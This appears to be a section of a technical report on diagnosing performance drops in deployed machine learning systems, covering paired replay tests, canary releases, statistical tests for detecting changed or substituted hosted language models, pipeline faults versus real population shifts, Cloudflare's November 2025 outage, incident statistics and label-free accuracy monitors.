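Replay can use fewer questions because both versions answer the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. Among the remaining questions, let b be the number that only the old version got right and c the number that only the new version got right. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to count toward b or c.

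Say the operator replays 1,000 graded questions. Two runs of the old version disagree on 120 of them, with each run doing better on about 60. The old and new versions disagree on 150, which isn't much more, but the new version is worse on 90 of these and better on 60. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time, so the new version has probably declined, even though most of the changed answers are ordinary variation.

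The power formula in the paper gives the number of questions to plan for. If a share f of the grades changes between versions, the operator needs

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)².

If 15% of grades change between the two versions (f = 15%), detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% takes about 1,300 questions. (Kübler and colleagues test only for a decline, which reduces this to about 1,030.) Pairing saves more questions when the two versions' answers are more consistent. If only 5% of grades changed, about 440 questions would be enough. If the answers were unrelated, about 34% of grades would change, and pairing would save nothing.

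The same method can detect small declines. In one test, Kübler and colleagues stored part of a small Llama model's working memory at lower precision, a common way to save money. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several sets of questions. Comparing the answers question by question gave a p-value of about 0.00002, whereas treating the two scores as independent would have overstated the uncertainty. The researchers also recommend dropping questions whose grades are unlikely to change, since these add cost but no information. That makes sense for detecting a slight loss of quality, but keeping some easy questions is safer for finding faults, because a broken system may fail questions that a healthy one always gets right.

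### Comparing versions on live traffic

Replay uses old inputs, so it can't show how two versions differ on inputs that have only just started arriving. If the old version still runs, operators can instead compare the two on live traffic. Both versions then receive the same mix of inputs, even when a sale or a new group of customers changes that mix.

In a canary release, the operator first gives a new version a small share of traffic and compares it with the old one. This limits the harm a bad version can do, but with a small share, only large problems show up quickly. If the bank sends 1% of its 100,000 daily payments to a new fraud model, the model handles 1,000 a day and should flag about 20. The team would notice within a day if a new version doubled the flag rate, because it would flag about 40. A rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 40 days to detect reliably. Detecting the same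 rise would take less than two days if each version received half of the traffic.

A parallel run sends a copy of each live input to the new version and records its output without acting on it. Users see only the old version's answers, so the risk to them is low, and because both versions answer the same inputs, the operator can use the paired test. Running both versions takes roughly twice the computing. A parallel run can't show how people react to the new version. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the answer they saw, so the comparison holds for only one turn at a time. If the model can send emails or make purchases, the operator must block the new version from doing so.

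If something looks wrong after a release has gone out to everyone, the operator can return a random half of traffic to the old version. In the fraud example, if the new version flags 4% of payments and the old one flags 2%, that would show that the release is responsible. If both flag 4%, either the payments have changed or the versions share a broken part, such as a failed join in a table that serves both. The old half therefore needs to run the old pipeline as well as the old model. Even then, both halves may rely on the same supplier's data, so a fault there would affect both.

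The split must be random. If the old version gets the European customers and the new one gets the rest, a difference between the versions' results could come from the customers. Assigning whole customers is usually better than assigning single payments, because nobody then switches between versions from one purchase to the next. But one customer's payments tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 payments from 100 customers contain less information than 1,000 payments from 1,000 customers, and the sample sizes above are too small when the split is by customer.

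### Checking a model that someone else runs

Many operators build their service on a language model that another company hosts. They can't see when the host changes the model or run the old version again, but they can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects one sample of answers from a trusted source, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date, and another from the service in question. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then calculates

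average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them.

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates it each time.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against models the researchers had compressed or watermarked, so it would detect a typical change about three times in four. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers and found several whose answers differed from the official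 model's. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Some services return the log probability of each likely next token (the logarithm of the P in the earlier formula) along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and test whether the average log probabilities have changed. In experiments with altered models, this test could detect a single step of additional training. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

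They then watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Two of the hosting companies replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer. The method also works only on services that return log probabilities, and only about 23% of the services the researchers could reach return them.

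In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time. The researchers sent each service up to five such prompts, each three times a day.

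A single prompt proves little with so few answers, because if the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match one time in four even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. The researchers averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

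The most recent of these tests prompts a model to choose from a short list, for example by picking a number at random. Models choose some options more often than others, and which ones they favour differs from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts and compare the counts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per prompt. A test costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. For those models, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over one service that ran the model it claimed and 15 that had substituted another.

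That average gives the honest case only a sixteenth of the weight, so it is consistent with the 5% false alarm rate that the researchers chose. An operator who ran the test every hour at that level could expect more than 400 false alarms a year, so they would need a stricter threshold.

Miao and colleagues also changed the settings or the system prompt while keeping the model the same, and the test often still detected a difference. Instructions such as answering in lowercase or in a structured format made the test reject DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. This is a serious weakness for someone trying to prove that a reseller swapped the model. It matters less for fault diagnosis, because the system prompt and settings are part of the deployed system, and a change to them is worth knowing about.

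None of these tests can establish whether the change did any harm. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between how much two services' answers differed and how much their scores differed on a programming test. An operator who gets an alert still needs to replay graded questions from their own application.

### How a fixed test misled people about ChatGPT

Graded questions can mislead too. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) reported how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, did on the same tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right about 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that the model had become worse.

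Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. In their AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They thought all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that the test had measured a change in which answer the models guessed. In a talk that October, they said they had found changed behaviour on certain prompts but no evidence of lost capability.

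Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The two accounts don't fully agree. If about half of the numbers were composite, a version that always answered "prime" would score about 50%, so the March version, at 84%, was probably doing more than guessing. The decline on this prompt was probably real, though much smaller than the original figures implied.

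The grading method can reverse a result. The study also asked for code and nothing else, but in June GPT-4 wrapped its code in extra markup. A commenter on the article in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology pointed out that without the markup, GPT-4's score on this task rose from 50% in March to 70% in June. The markup would have broken an application that ran the raw output, even though a person reading the code would have found it better.

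Researchers care whether a model has lost an ability or just responds differently to one way of asking. An operator whose application depends on that way of asking has a fault in either case, though a new prompt may fix it.

A fraud team could make the same mistake as a test that uses primes but no composites if it replayed only confirmed frauds. A version that flagged every payment would score 100%, and one that had become more careful to avoid flagging honest customers might look worse. The replay set should also contain honest payments, and the team should count missed frauds and mistaken flags separately.

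## Second check: did the world change, or only the data recorded about it?

If a replay shows no difference, the operator next needs to check whether the new inputs are accurate. For example, a supplier might have started sending payment amounts in cents instead of dollars. Replaying last month's payments wouldn't reveal this, because those amounts are in dollars.

The shift in the recorded data doesn't reveal the cause either. Take the music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, and suppose the share with no recorded listening rises from 20% to 40%. Let q be the share of subscribers who really aren't listening. Let f be the share for whom the join to the listening table fails, so that the pipeline records a zero. If the join fails at random, then

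share with no recorded listening = q + (1 − q) f.

This share is 40% if twice as many people have stopped listening and every join works (q = 40%, f = 0). It is also 40% if nobody has changed their habits and a quarter of the joins fail (q = 20%, f = 25%), or if somewhat more people have stopped listening and some joins fail (q = 30%, f ≈ 14%). One equation can't determine two unknowns, so collecting more of the same data won't help. The operator has to measure q or f separately, for example by counting failed joins.

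### What happens if the operator guesses wrong

When labels arrive late, operators can estimate a model's current accuracy from older cases with known outcomes. Two methods for this, reweighting and optimal transport, depend on opposite assumptions about why the data changed.

Suppose the streaming model predicts that everyone with no recorded listening will leave and everyone else will stay. In the reference period, 60% of the people with no recorded listening left, as did 5% of the others. The model was therefore right about 60% of the first group, 95% of the second, and 88% overall.

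Reweighting (also called importance weighting) makes the old data resemble the new data by counting some old cases more heavily. Each old case with recorded features x* gets the weight

w(x*) = P_now(x*) / P_reference(x*).

Subscribers with no listening get a weight of 0.40/0.20, or 2, and the others get 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The estimated accuracy is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60%, or 81%. This estimate is correct if people really have stopped listening and leave at the same rate as inactive subscribers did before.

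Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible. It then gives each new record the outcome of the old record it was paired with. Out of 1,000 new records, 600 show listening and are paired with old records that do too. Another 200 show no listening and are paired with old records that also show none. The remaining 200 show no listening either, but are paired with old records that do, and only 5% of the people in those old records left. The model predicts that all 200 will leave and is counted wrong on 190 of them, so the estimated accuracy drops to 70%. That estimate is correct if the join has failed, because these people are still listening and are no more likely to leave than before.

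| What really happened | True accuracy | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped listening | 81% | 81% | 70% |
| A quarter of the joins failed | 70% | 81% | 70% |

Each method gives the same estimate in both rows, because the recorded data are identical.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues measured these errors on public data from a music streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity subscribers, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted leavers who leave) and recall (the share of leavers the model identifies). The table gives the average error over 30 random draws.

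| What changed | Error from reweighting | Error from optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An error of 0.41 makes an estimate useless. The smaller errors are also worse than they look, because assuming that F1 hadn't changed gave an error of 0.09 for the failed join and 0.06 when both had changed. An operator who reweighted the data without noticing the failed join would have done better to make that assumption instead.

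### Six faults and the records that expose them

To avoid guessing, the operator needs records of how the pipeline produced each value. Feature stores and workflow tools often keep these records already. Leest and colleagues describe six common faults, two each for missing, stale and inconsistent data.

| Fault | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | More subscribers have no age | Whether the value was blank before the pipeline filled it in |
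| Failed join | The profile table finds no match, so age and country are both missing | Whether each join found a match |
| Stale snapshot | The daily summary of listening stops refreshing | The age of the summary at each prediction |
| Delayed events | The latest events haven't reached the running totals | The gap between the prediction and the last event processed |
| Changed mapping | A payment code now leads to a different payment type | The code alongside the resulting type |
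| Changed workflow | A software update alters the units of several amounts | The version that computed each row |

These records cover only the parts of the pipeline that someone has thought to monitor, so a fault anywhere else will still look like a change in the population.

### Estimating accuracy when both have changed

With these records, an operator can reproduce a fault on old data and see how it affects the model. Suppose the streaming service finds that one join in seven is failing and that, among subscribers whose join worked, 30% have no listening activity, up from 20%. The two unknowns are then q = 30% and f = 1/7.

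The service takes old records with known outcomes and reweights them so that 30% of subscribers are inactive. It then sets listening to zero for one record in seven, runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with what those subscribers did. Accuracy is 75.5%. Without the added zeros it is 84.5%, so repairing the join would recover 9 percentage points. The other 3.5 points of the fall from 88% come from the change in listening, so repairing the pipeline would not recover them.

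The weights must come from data that the fault didn't affect. That data can be fields from another source or, as in this example, the rows where the join worked. But if joins fail mostly for subscribers who signed up through one partner, the remaining rows no longer represent all subscribers, and the weights will be wrong.

Leest and colleagues tested this combined method on twelve benchmark datasets and on records of streaming subscribers, taxi trips and Lending Club loans. The populations in these datasets already differed between periods or groups, and the researchers added the faults. The table gives the average error in estimated F1, in hundredths. It leaves out the taxi data because the taxi model predicts a duration and has no F1 score.

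| Data | Fault | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets | Missing | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Benchmark datasets | Inconsistent | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Streaming | Missing | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Streaming | Stale | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Streaming | Inconsistent | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Loans | Missing | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
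| Loans | Inconsistent | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The combined method did best on the benchmark and streaming data, but on the loans, assuming no change was slightly better. An error of 7 or 8 hundredths is also large for an operator who tolerates at most 3. These results are better evidence that the method improves on its rivals than that it can replace labels.

The combined method may be more useful for deciding what to repair first. The researchers simulated twelve weeks of the streaming service with five faults and a 37-day wait for labels. In week 6, correcting the payment mapping would have helped the most, while repairing the profile join would have helped little, even though it was failing for many subscribers. In week 9, correcting the units of the payment amounts was by far the best repair. The combined method identified it, but a version that ignored the change in population predicted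 that this repair would make the model slightly worse.

In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date listening summary would have lowered F1, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision. A correct repair can therefore lower a model's score, at least for a time. The team should still fix known errors in the data, but it should expect the score to change and check the alert thresholds afterwards.

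The combined method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and the researchers didn't establish its cause. Reweighting can only account for changes in the fields it uses, so the estimate won't reflect concept drift, in which subscribers with similar values in those fields start to behave differently.

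The researchers simulated all the faults in these tests and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified them correctly. They relaxed this assumption in a test with four faults at once, where the estimates improved with each fault the operator knew about. They didn't test what happens when the operator identifies the wrong fault, which seems likely enough in a real incident. The method also hasn't been tried in a working service. Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence, so the operator doesn't need to identify the fault, but they depend on that confidence being reliable for the new inputs.

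### Checking the pipeline

An operator can tell a pipeline fault from a change in the population without the full method. In the fraud example, where the flag rate doubled one Monday, a few checks would usually be enough, and it makes sense to start with the quickest.

The team should first list what changed shortly before the flag rate began to rise, which may be hours before the alert. The list should include database permissions, suppliers' formats and business rules as well as new versions of the model. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a Google engineer's slides on running these systems, includes software, configuration and the data themselves among the places where changes happen. If the jump began minutes after a change, that change is the first to suspect, although the timing could be a coincidence because sales and advertising campaigns also tend to start on the hour.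 An empty list is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because suppliers don't always announce their changes.

The team next checks for missing values, which it must count before the pipeline fills them in. Looking at which fields are blank together helps locate the fault. If only the account age is missing, the fault is probably in that field, but if the account's country and contact details are missing too, the whole table may be unavailable.

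Stale data are harder to notice because every value is plausible. If the count of a customer's payments in the past hour is running 20 minutes late, a thief's rapid purchases will look like ordinary shopping. The team can compare each table's age with its usual age at that time and day of the week. For example, a summary that refreshes every Sunday should be six days old on a Saturday.

The share of joins that find a match is the most direct evidence in this example. Suppose it has fallen from 99% to 80%. An identifier may have changed, but a sale could have a similar effect if new customers don't enter the account table until the following night. The team should look up 20 or 30 of the unmatched customers in the bank's main account system. If most have held accounts for years, the join is broken.

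The software version matters most when an update is only partly installed. If half the servers run the new pipeline and customers reach servers at random, the team can compare the two halves as it would in a canary release. It can also compute a raw payment's features with both versions and check whether the results match.

Google has automated a similar comparison. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, its system logs samples of the data that reach a model in service and sends them back to the training pipeline, where a data validator compares them with the corresponding training rows. Because both rows describe the same case, a difference in a feature's value suggests a problem in the pipeline. However, some values, such as a running count of clicks, can differ just because the two systems looked them up at different times.

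Finally, the team can examine fields that the suspected fault can't affect. Leest and colleagues borrow the term "negative controls" for these. Payment amount, type of shop and time of day come with the transaction, so a broken account table can't alter them. If a sale has brought in new customers, some of these fields should have changed too. An independent count from the sign-up system is better still. If recorded new accounts have doubled but sign-ups haven't, the account ages are probably wrong.

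A negative control has to be a field that would change if the population did. Payment currency would be a poor choice, because customers in a domestic sale pay in the same currency as everyone else. A change in the control doesn't rule out a pipeline fault, since a join can fail during a sale. In that case, the team needs both the number of failed joins and an estimate of how far the population has changed.

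A bug in an app's interface that forces users to change their behaviour would pass most of these checks. Huyen's course notes, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), list it among the internal errors that can look like drift. The new data are accurate, because people really are behaving differently, and the model may be handling them as well as it can. But the remedy is to fix the app, so the first list of recent changes should include changes to the product.

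### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and its customers can use the score to block unwanted traffic. On 18 November 2025, a fault in the data supplied to this model brought down much of the network, and for a time the company thought it was under attack.

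Cloudflare's own report (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Every five minutes, a database query generates a file listing the features the bot model uses. The query requested the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. It had returned one set of columns until the change, when it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so many features were listed more than once.

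The model used about 60 features, and the software set aside memory for up to 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that read it. Websites that depended on Cloudflare began showing error pages within half an hour of the permissions change.

An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, and Cloudflare opened an incident call four minutes later. The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network received a file every five minutes, recovering when the file was good and failing when it was bad.

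The engineers suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. There had been several such attacks recently. Cloudflare's status page also went down at about the same time, even though another company hosted it. This was a coincidence, but it made some of the team think an attacker was targeting both.

In this report's terms, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an unusual input when the cause was a pipeline fault. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside observation, reported that the network was still reachable but its servers were returning errors. That evidence alone doesn't rule out an attack, because overloaded servers can also return errors. Comparing the good and bad files would have been more informative, because a flood of traffic could not have duplicated the rows.

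The engineers first worked on a storage service that was returning errors, but the fault was causing those errors. At 13:05 they switched that service and Cloudflare's login product to an older version of the traffic-handling software. This reduced the damage but didn't remove the fault, because the older software read the same file. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped the system from generating new files, tested an earlier one and sent it to the whole network at 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, and the remaining services were back by 17:06.

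The order of those last steps was important. If the engineers had restored the old file while the query was still running, a new bad file could have replaced it within five minutes.

The older software had also failed, but less obviously. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules for blocking bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors. The sudden rise in blocked traffic might have looked to them like a wave of bots. The scores would have shown otherwise, because even a severe attack wouldn't give every visitor the same score.

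A simple check could have stopped the bad file before it left the database. The number of features should not have jumped from about 60 to more than 200 in five minutes, and no feature name should have appeared twice. Cloudflare has since said it will check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. It also plans to add more switches that can turn off a single software feature across the network.

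### How often the cause is a broken part

Past outages suggest that ordinary engineering faults are common in machine learning systems. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to review failures of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a pipeline across many computers.

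Huyen reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Some came from mistakes in scheduling work, and others from data pipeline errors, such as joining sources incorrectly. McGlohon says the same review found that 30% of causes were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Huyen's figures would put the machine learning share at 38% (36 of 96), so the two probably classify causes slightly differently.

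Newer counts cover language models and other generative AI. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. They classified the causes of the serious ones as follows:

| Cause | Share of serious incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out graphics chips | 27.2% |
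| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators | 12.7% |

A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found a different mix of causes in 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% came from the inference engine, the software that runs the model, mostly because requests timed out or servers ran out of resources. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational problems for 4%. The change from the earlier study doesn't necessarily mean engines have become less reliable, because the two studies used different categories and looked at different services.

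*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users who run open models themselves. Here too, the main problems came from the software environment, configuration and deployment, and flaws in the models played a smaller part.

An operator shouldn't treat any of these shares as the probability that the next alarm is a fault. Researchers compiled them from incident records and users' reports of failures, which exist because something stopped working, so they may leave out cases where a model handles a new group of customers badly. Huyen cites a more relevant figure from the technology chief of a monitoring company, who estimated that human error caused 80% of the drift its service detected. But this is one person's estimate, given second-hand, and the company had an interest in the subject. A team that records the cause of each of its own alarms will soon have a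 better figure.

The counts are also skewed towards faults that produce an error message. All 156 incidents in the study by Ranganathan and colleagues have an error code, and only about five involved invalid output from a misconfigured model. In the earlier Microsoft study, 14.5% of serious incidents involved bad output from a service that appeared to be working. One cause was faulty graphics chips, which could make a model produce gibberish. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service, and note that users were often the ones who noticed invalid output.

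*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that send requests to several language model providers, describes the most dangerous failures as overwhelmingly silent. The server reports success while the content of the answer is corrupt. Standard monitoring tools can't detect these failures, so incident counts probably understate how common they are.

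## Third check: can the model handle the new inputs?

When replay finds no fault and the pipeline's records are accurate, the inputs have changed. The operator must then check whether the model still performs well on them. In the fraud example, the bank now knows that the extra flags involve customers from a new country, but it won't know for weeks which of their payments were fraudulent.

Some methods for judging a model without labels give each input its own score, so the bank can have a person review doubtful payments. Others estimate how well the model performs on a whole batch, such as a day's payments from the new country.

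### Scores for single inputs

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the usual reason for it is that neural networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data. Safety authorities such as EASA, the European aviation regulator, have stressed the need for such detection. A detector scores each input, and the operator withholds the model's answer if the score passes a chosen limit.

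The easiest score to compute is the model's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any answer. If the fraud model estimates a 45% chance of fraud, its answer is "honest" and its confidence is 55%.

Other detectors measure distance from the training data. Before a neural network produces an output, it turns the input into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Write r for this list, μ_c for the average list among training cases of class c, and Σ for the covariance, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

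d(x) = min over c of (r − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ_c).

If the list had only one number, this would be the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average.

A density score needs a separate model, trained without labels, that estimates p(x), a measure of how common inputs like x were in the training data. Rare inputs get a low density.

### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

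Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some that the model answers correctly and accept some that it gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues illustrated this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) by brightening photographs of animals and vehicles. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

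A perfect detector of brightened photographs, given 1,000 originals and 1,000 photographs brightened by a factor of 2, would reject all the brightened ones, although the classifier gets 804 of them right. It would accept all the originals, including 63 that the classifier gets wrong. It would discard 804 correct answers to stop 196 wrong ones, and let through about a quarter of the classifier's errors.

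In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism, arguing that detectors built on an ordinary classifier can't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs at all. A distance score shows whether the model's internal representation of an input is unusual, and a confidence score shows whether one of the known answers is clearly ahead of the others, but neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

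Distance can miss unfamiliar inputs because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. A randomly chosen dog picture had about a 54% chance of a larger Mahalanobis distance than a randomly chosen picture from the familiar classes. This probability is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

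Confidence was sometimes low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Photographs that contained several objects got low confidence, although they came from the same collection as the training images. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models with the limit set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

Density may look like the principled choice, but it supplies only half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x comes from the new source depends on the ratio

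p(x | new) / p(x),

and a model of the training data gives only the denominator. In one of the paper's examples, the old data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the new data follow an identical curve centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 were equally common in the old data, so they get the same density score. Yet 2 is about seven times as common in the new data as in the old, while −2 is about 400 times rarer.

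The usual remedies helped only in part. Training on examples of outliers improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the new inputs resembled the examples in that class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else" examples, could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Performance improved slowly as models got larger. With the largest model, even a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC.

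### Judging scores by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues gave the best reply to this criticism three years before the criticism appeared. They argued that a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong answers, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. They recommend testing whether monitors reject the inputs that the model gets wrong.

By that standard, some of the failures that Li and colleagues report look less serious. A photograph of several objects may be familiar, but the classifier is more likely to mislabel it, so low confidence is useful there. Li and colleagues also count as a failure a check based on confidence scores that accepted more than 95% of the inputs in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that the language model hadn't trained on. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers as the model's training data, so much of that confidence may have been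 justified.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites work showing that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well above chance. It also cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely did better than confidence.

Some published failures also come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

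The reply doesn't cover inputs whose right answer isn't among the model's options. A classifier whose only options are "cat" and "dog" will always be wrong about an airplane, and its confidence may still be high. This is less of a problem for the fraud model, because a payment from the new country is still either fraudulent or legitimate, than for a model that sorts support messages into fixed categories. A new product may bring complaints that fit none of those categories.

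The bank can reasonably use the model's confidence to choose which payments a person should look at first. But confidence doesn't directly measure how many of the new country's payments the model is getting wrong.

### A confidence threshold fitted on old data

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. The operator takes labelled cases from the reference period and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new inputs below that threshold is the estimated error rate for the new inputs.

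Suppose the model answers ten reference inputs with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 93, 90, 86, 81, 76, 68 and 55%, and gets the ones at 90% and 55% wrong. Two of the ten inputs fall below a threshold of 72%, which matches the error rate of 20%. One wrong answer is above the threshold and one right answer is below it, but the method only requires the counts to match.

Ten new inputs then arrive, with confidences of 98, 94, 89, 83, 78, 71, 66, 62, 57 and 52%. Five are below 72%, so the estimated error rate is 50%. A real estimate would use thousands of inputs.

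The method estimates accuracy, and the operator decides how large a drop to tolerate before raising an alarm. The detection and false alarm rates depend on that choice. The estimate goes wrong when the model's confidence stops reflecting its accuracy. If every payment from the new country got a confidence of 95% and the model misjudged half of them, the estimated accuracy would be 100%. Amoukou and colleagues include this among several methods that may work well in practice but can't offer guarantees, because they depend on correlations that don't always hold.

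### Disagreement between models that fit the old data equally well

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree on familiar inputs, where the data determine the answer, but can differ more on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a monitor called D3M.

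Training hundreds of models would take a lot of compute, so D3M trains one network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. It then samples from that range instead of running many slightly different models.

Suppose the bank works in batches of 50 payments. For a batch from the reference period, D3M draws 100 alternative sets of answers and calculates the share of payments on which each set differs from the model's ordinary answers. It records the largest of these 100 shares, then repeats this for many other reference batches. If the largest share is below 16% in nine batches out of ten, the bank sets the limit at 16% and accepts a false alarm on one unchanged batch in ten. A batch from the new country with a largest share of 30% would raise an alarm.

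Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The heart disease data came from different hospitals, the photographs from a later attempt to recreate the CIFAR-10 collection, and the tissue slides from hospitals that stain and scan them differently. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm when the false alarm rate was set at 10% on unchanged data. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method.

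| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Detectron was usually better with larger batches, but it has to keep the original training data and retrain a model during monitoring. D3M doesn't have to do either, which helps a hospital that isn't allowed to store old patient records next to the model. But D3M's results were less consistent. On the heart disease data, its detection rate fell to 25% with 20 inputs and varied widely from one run to the next.

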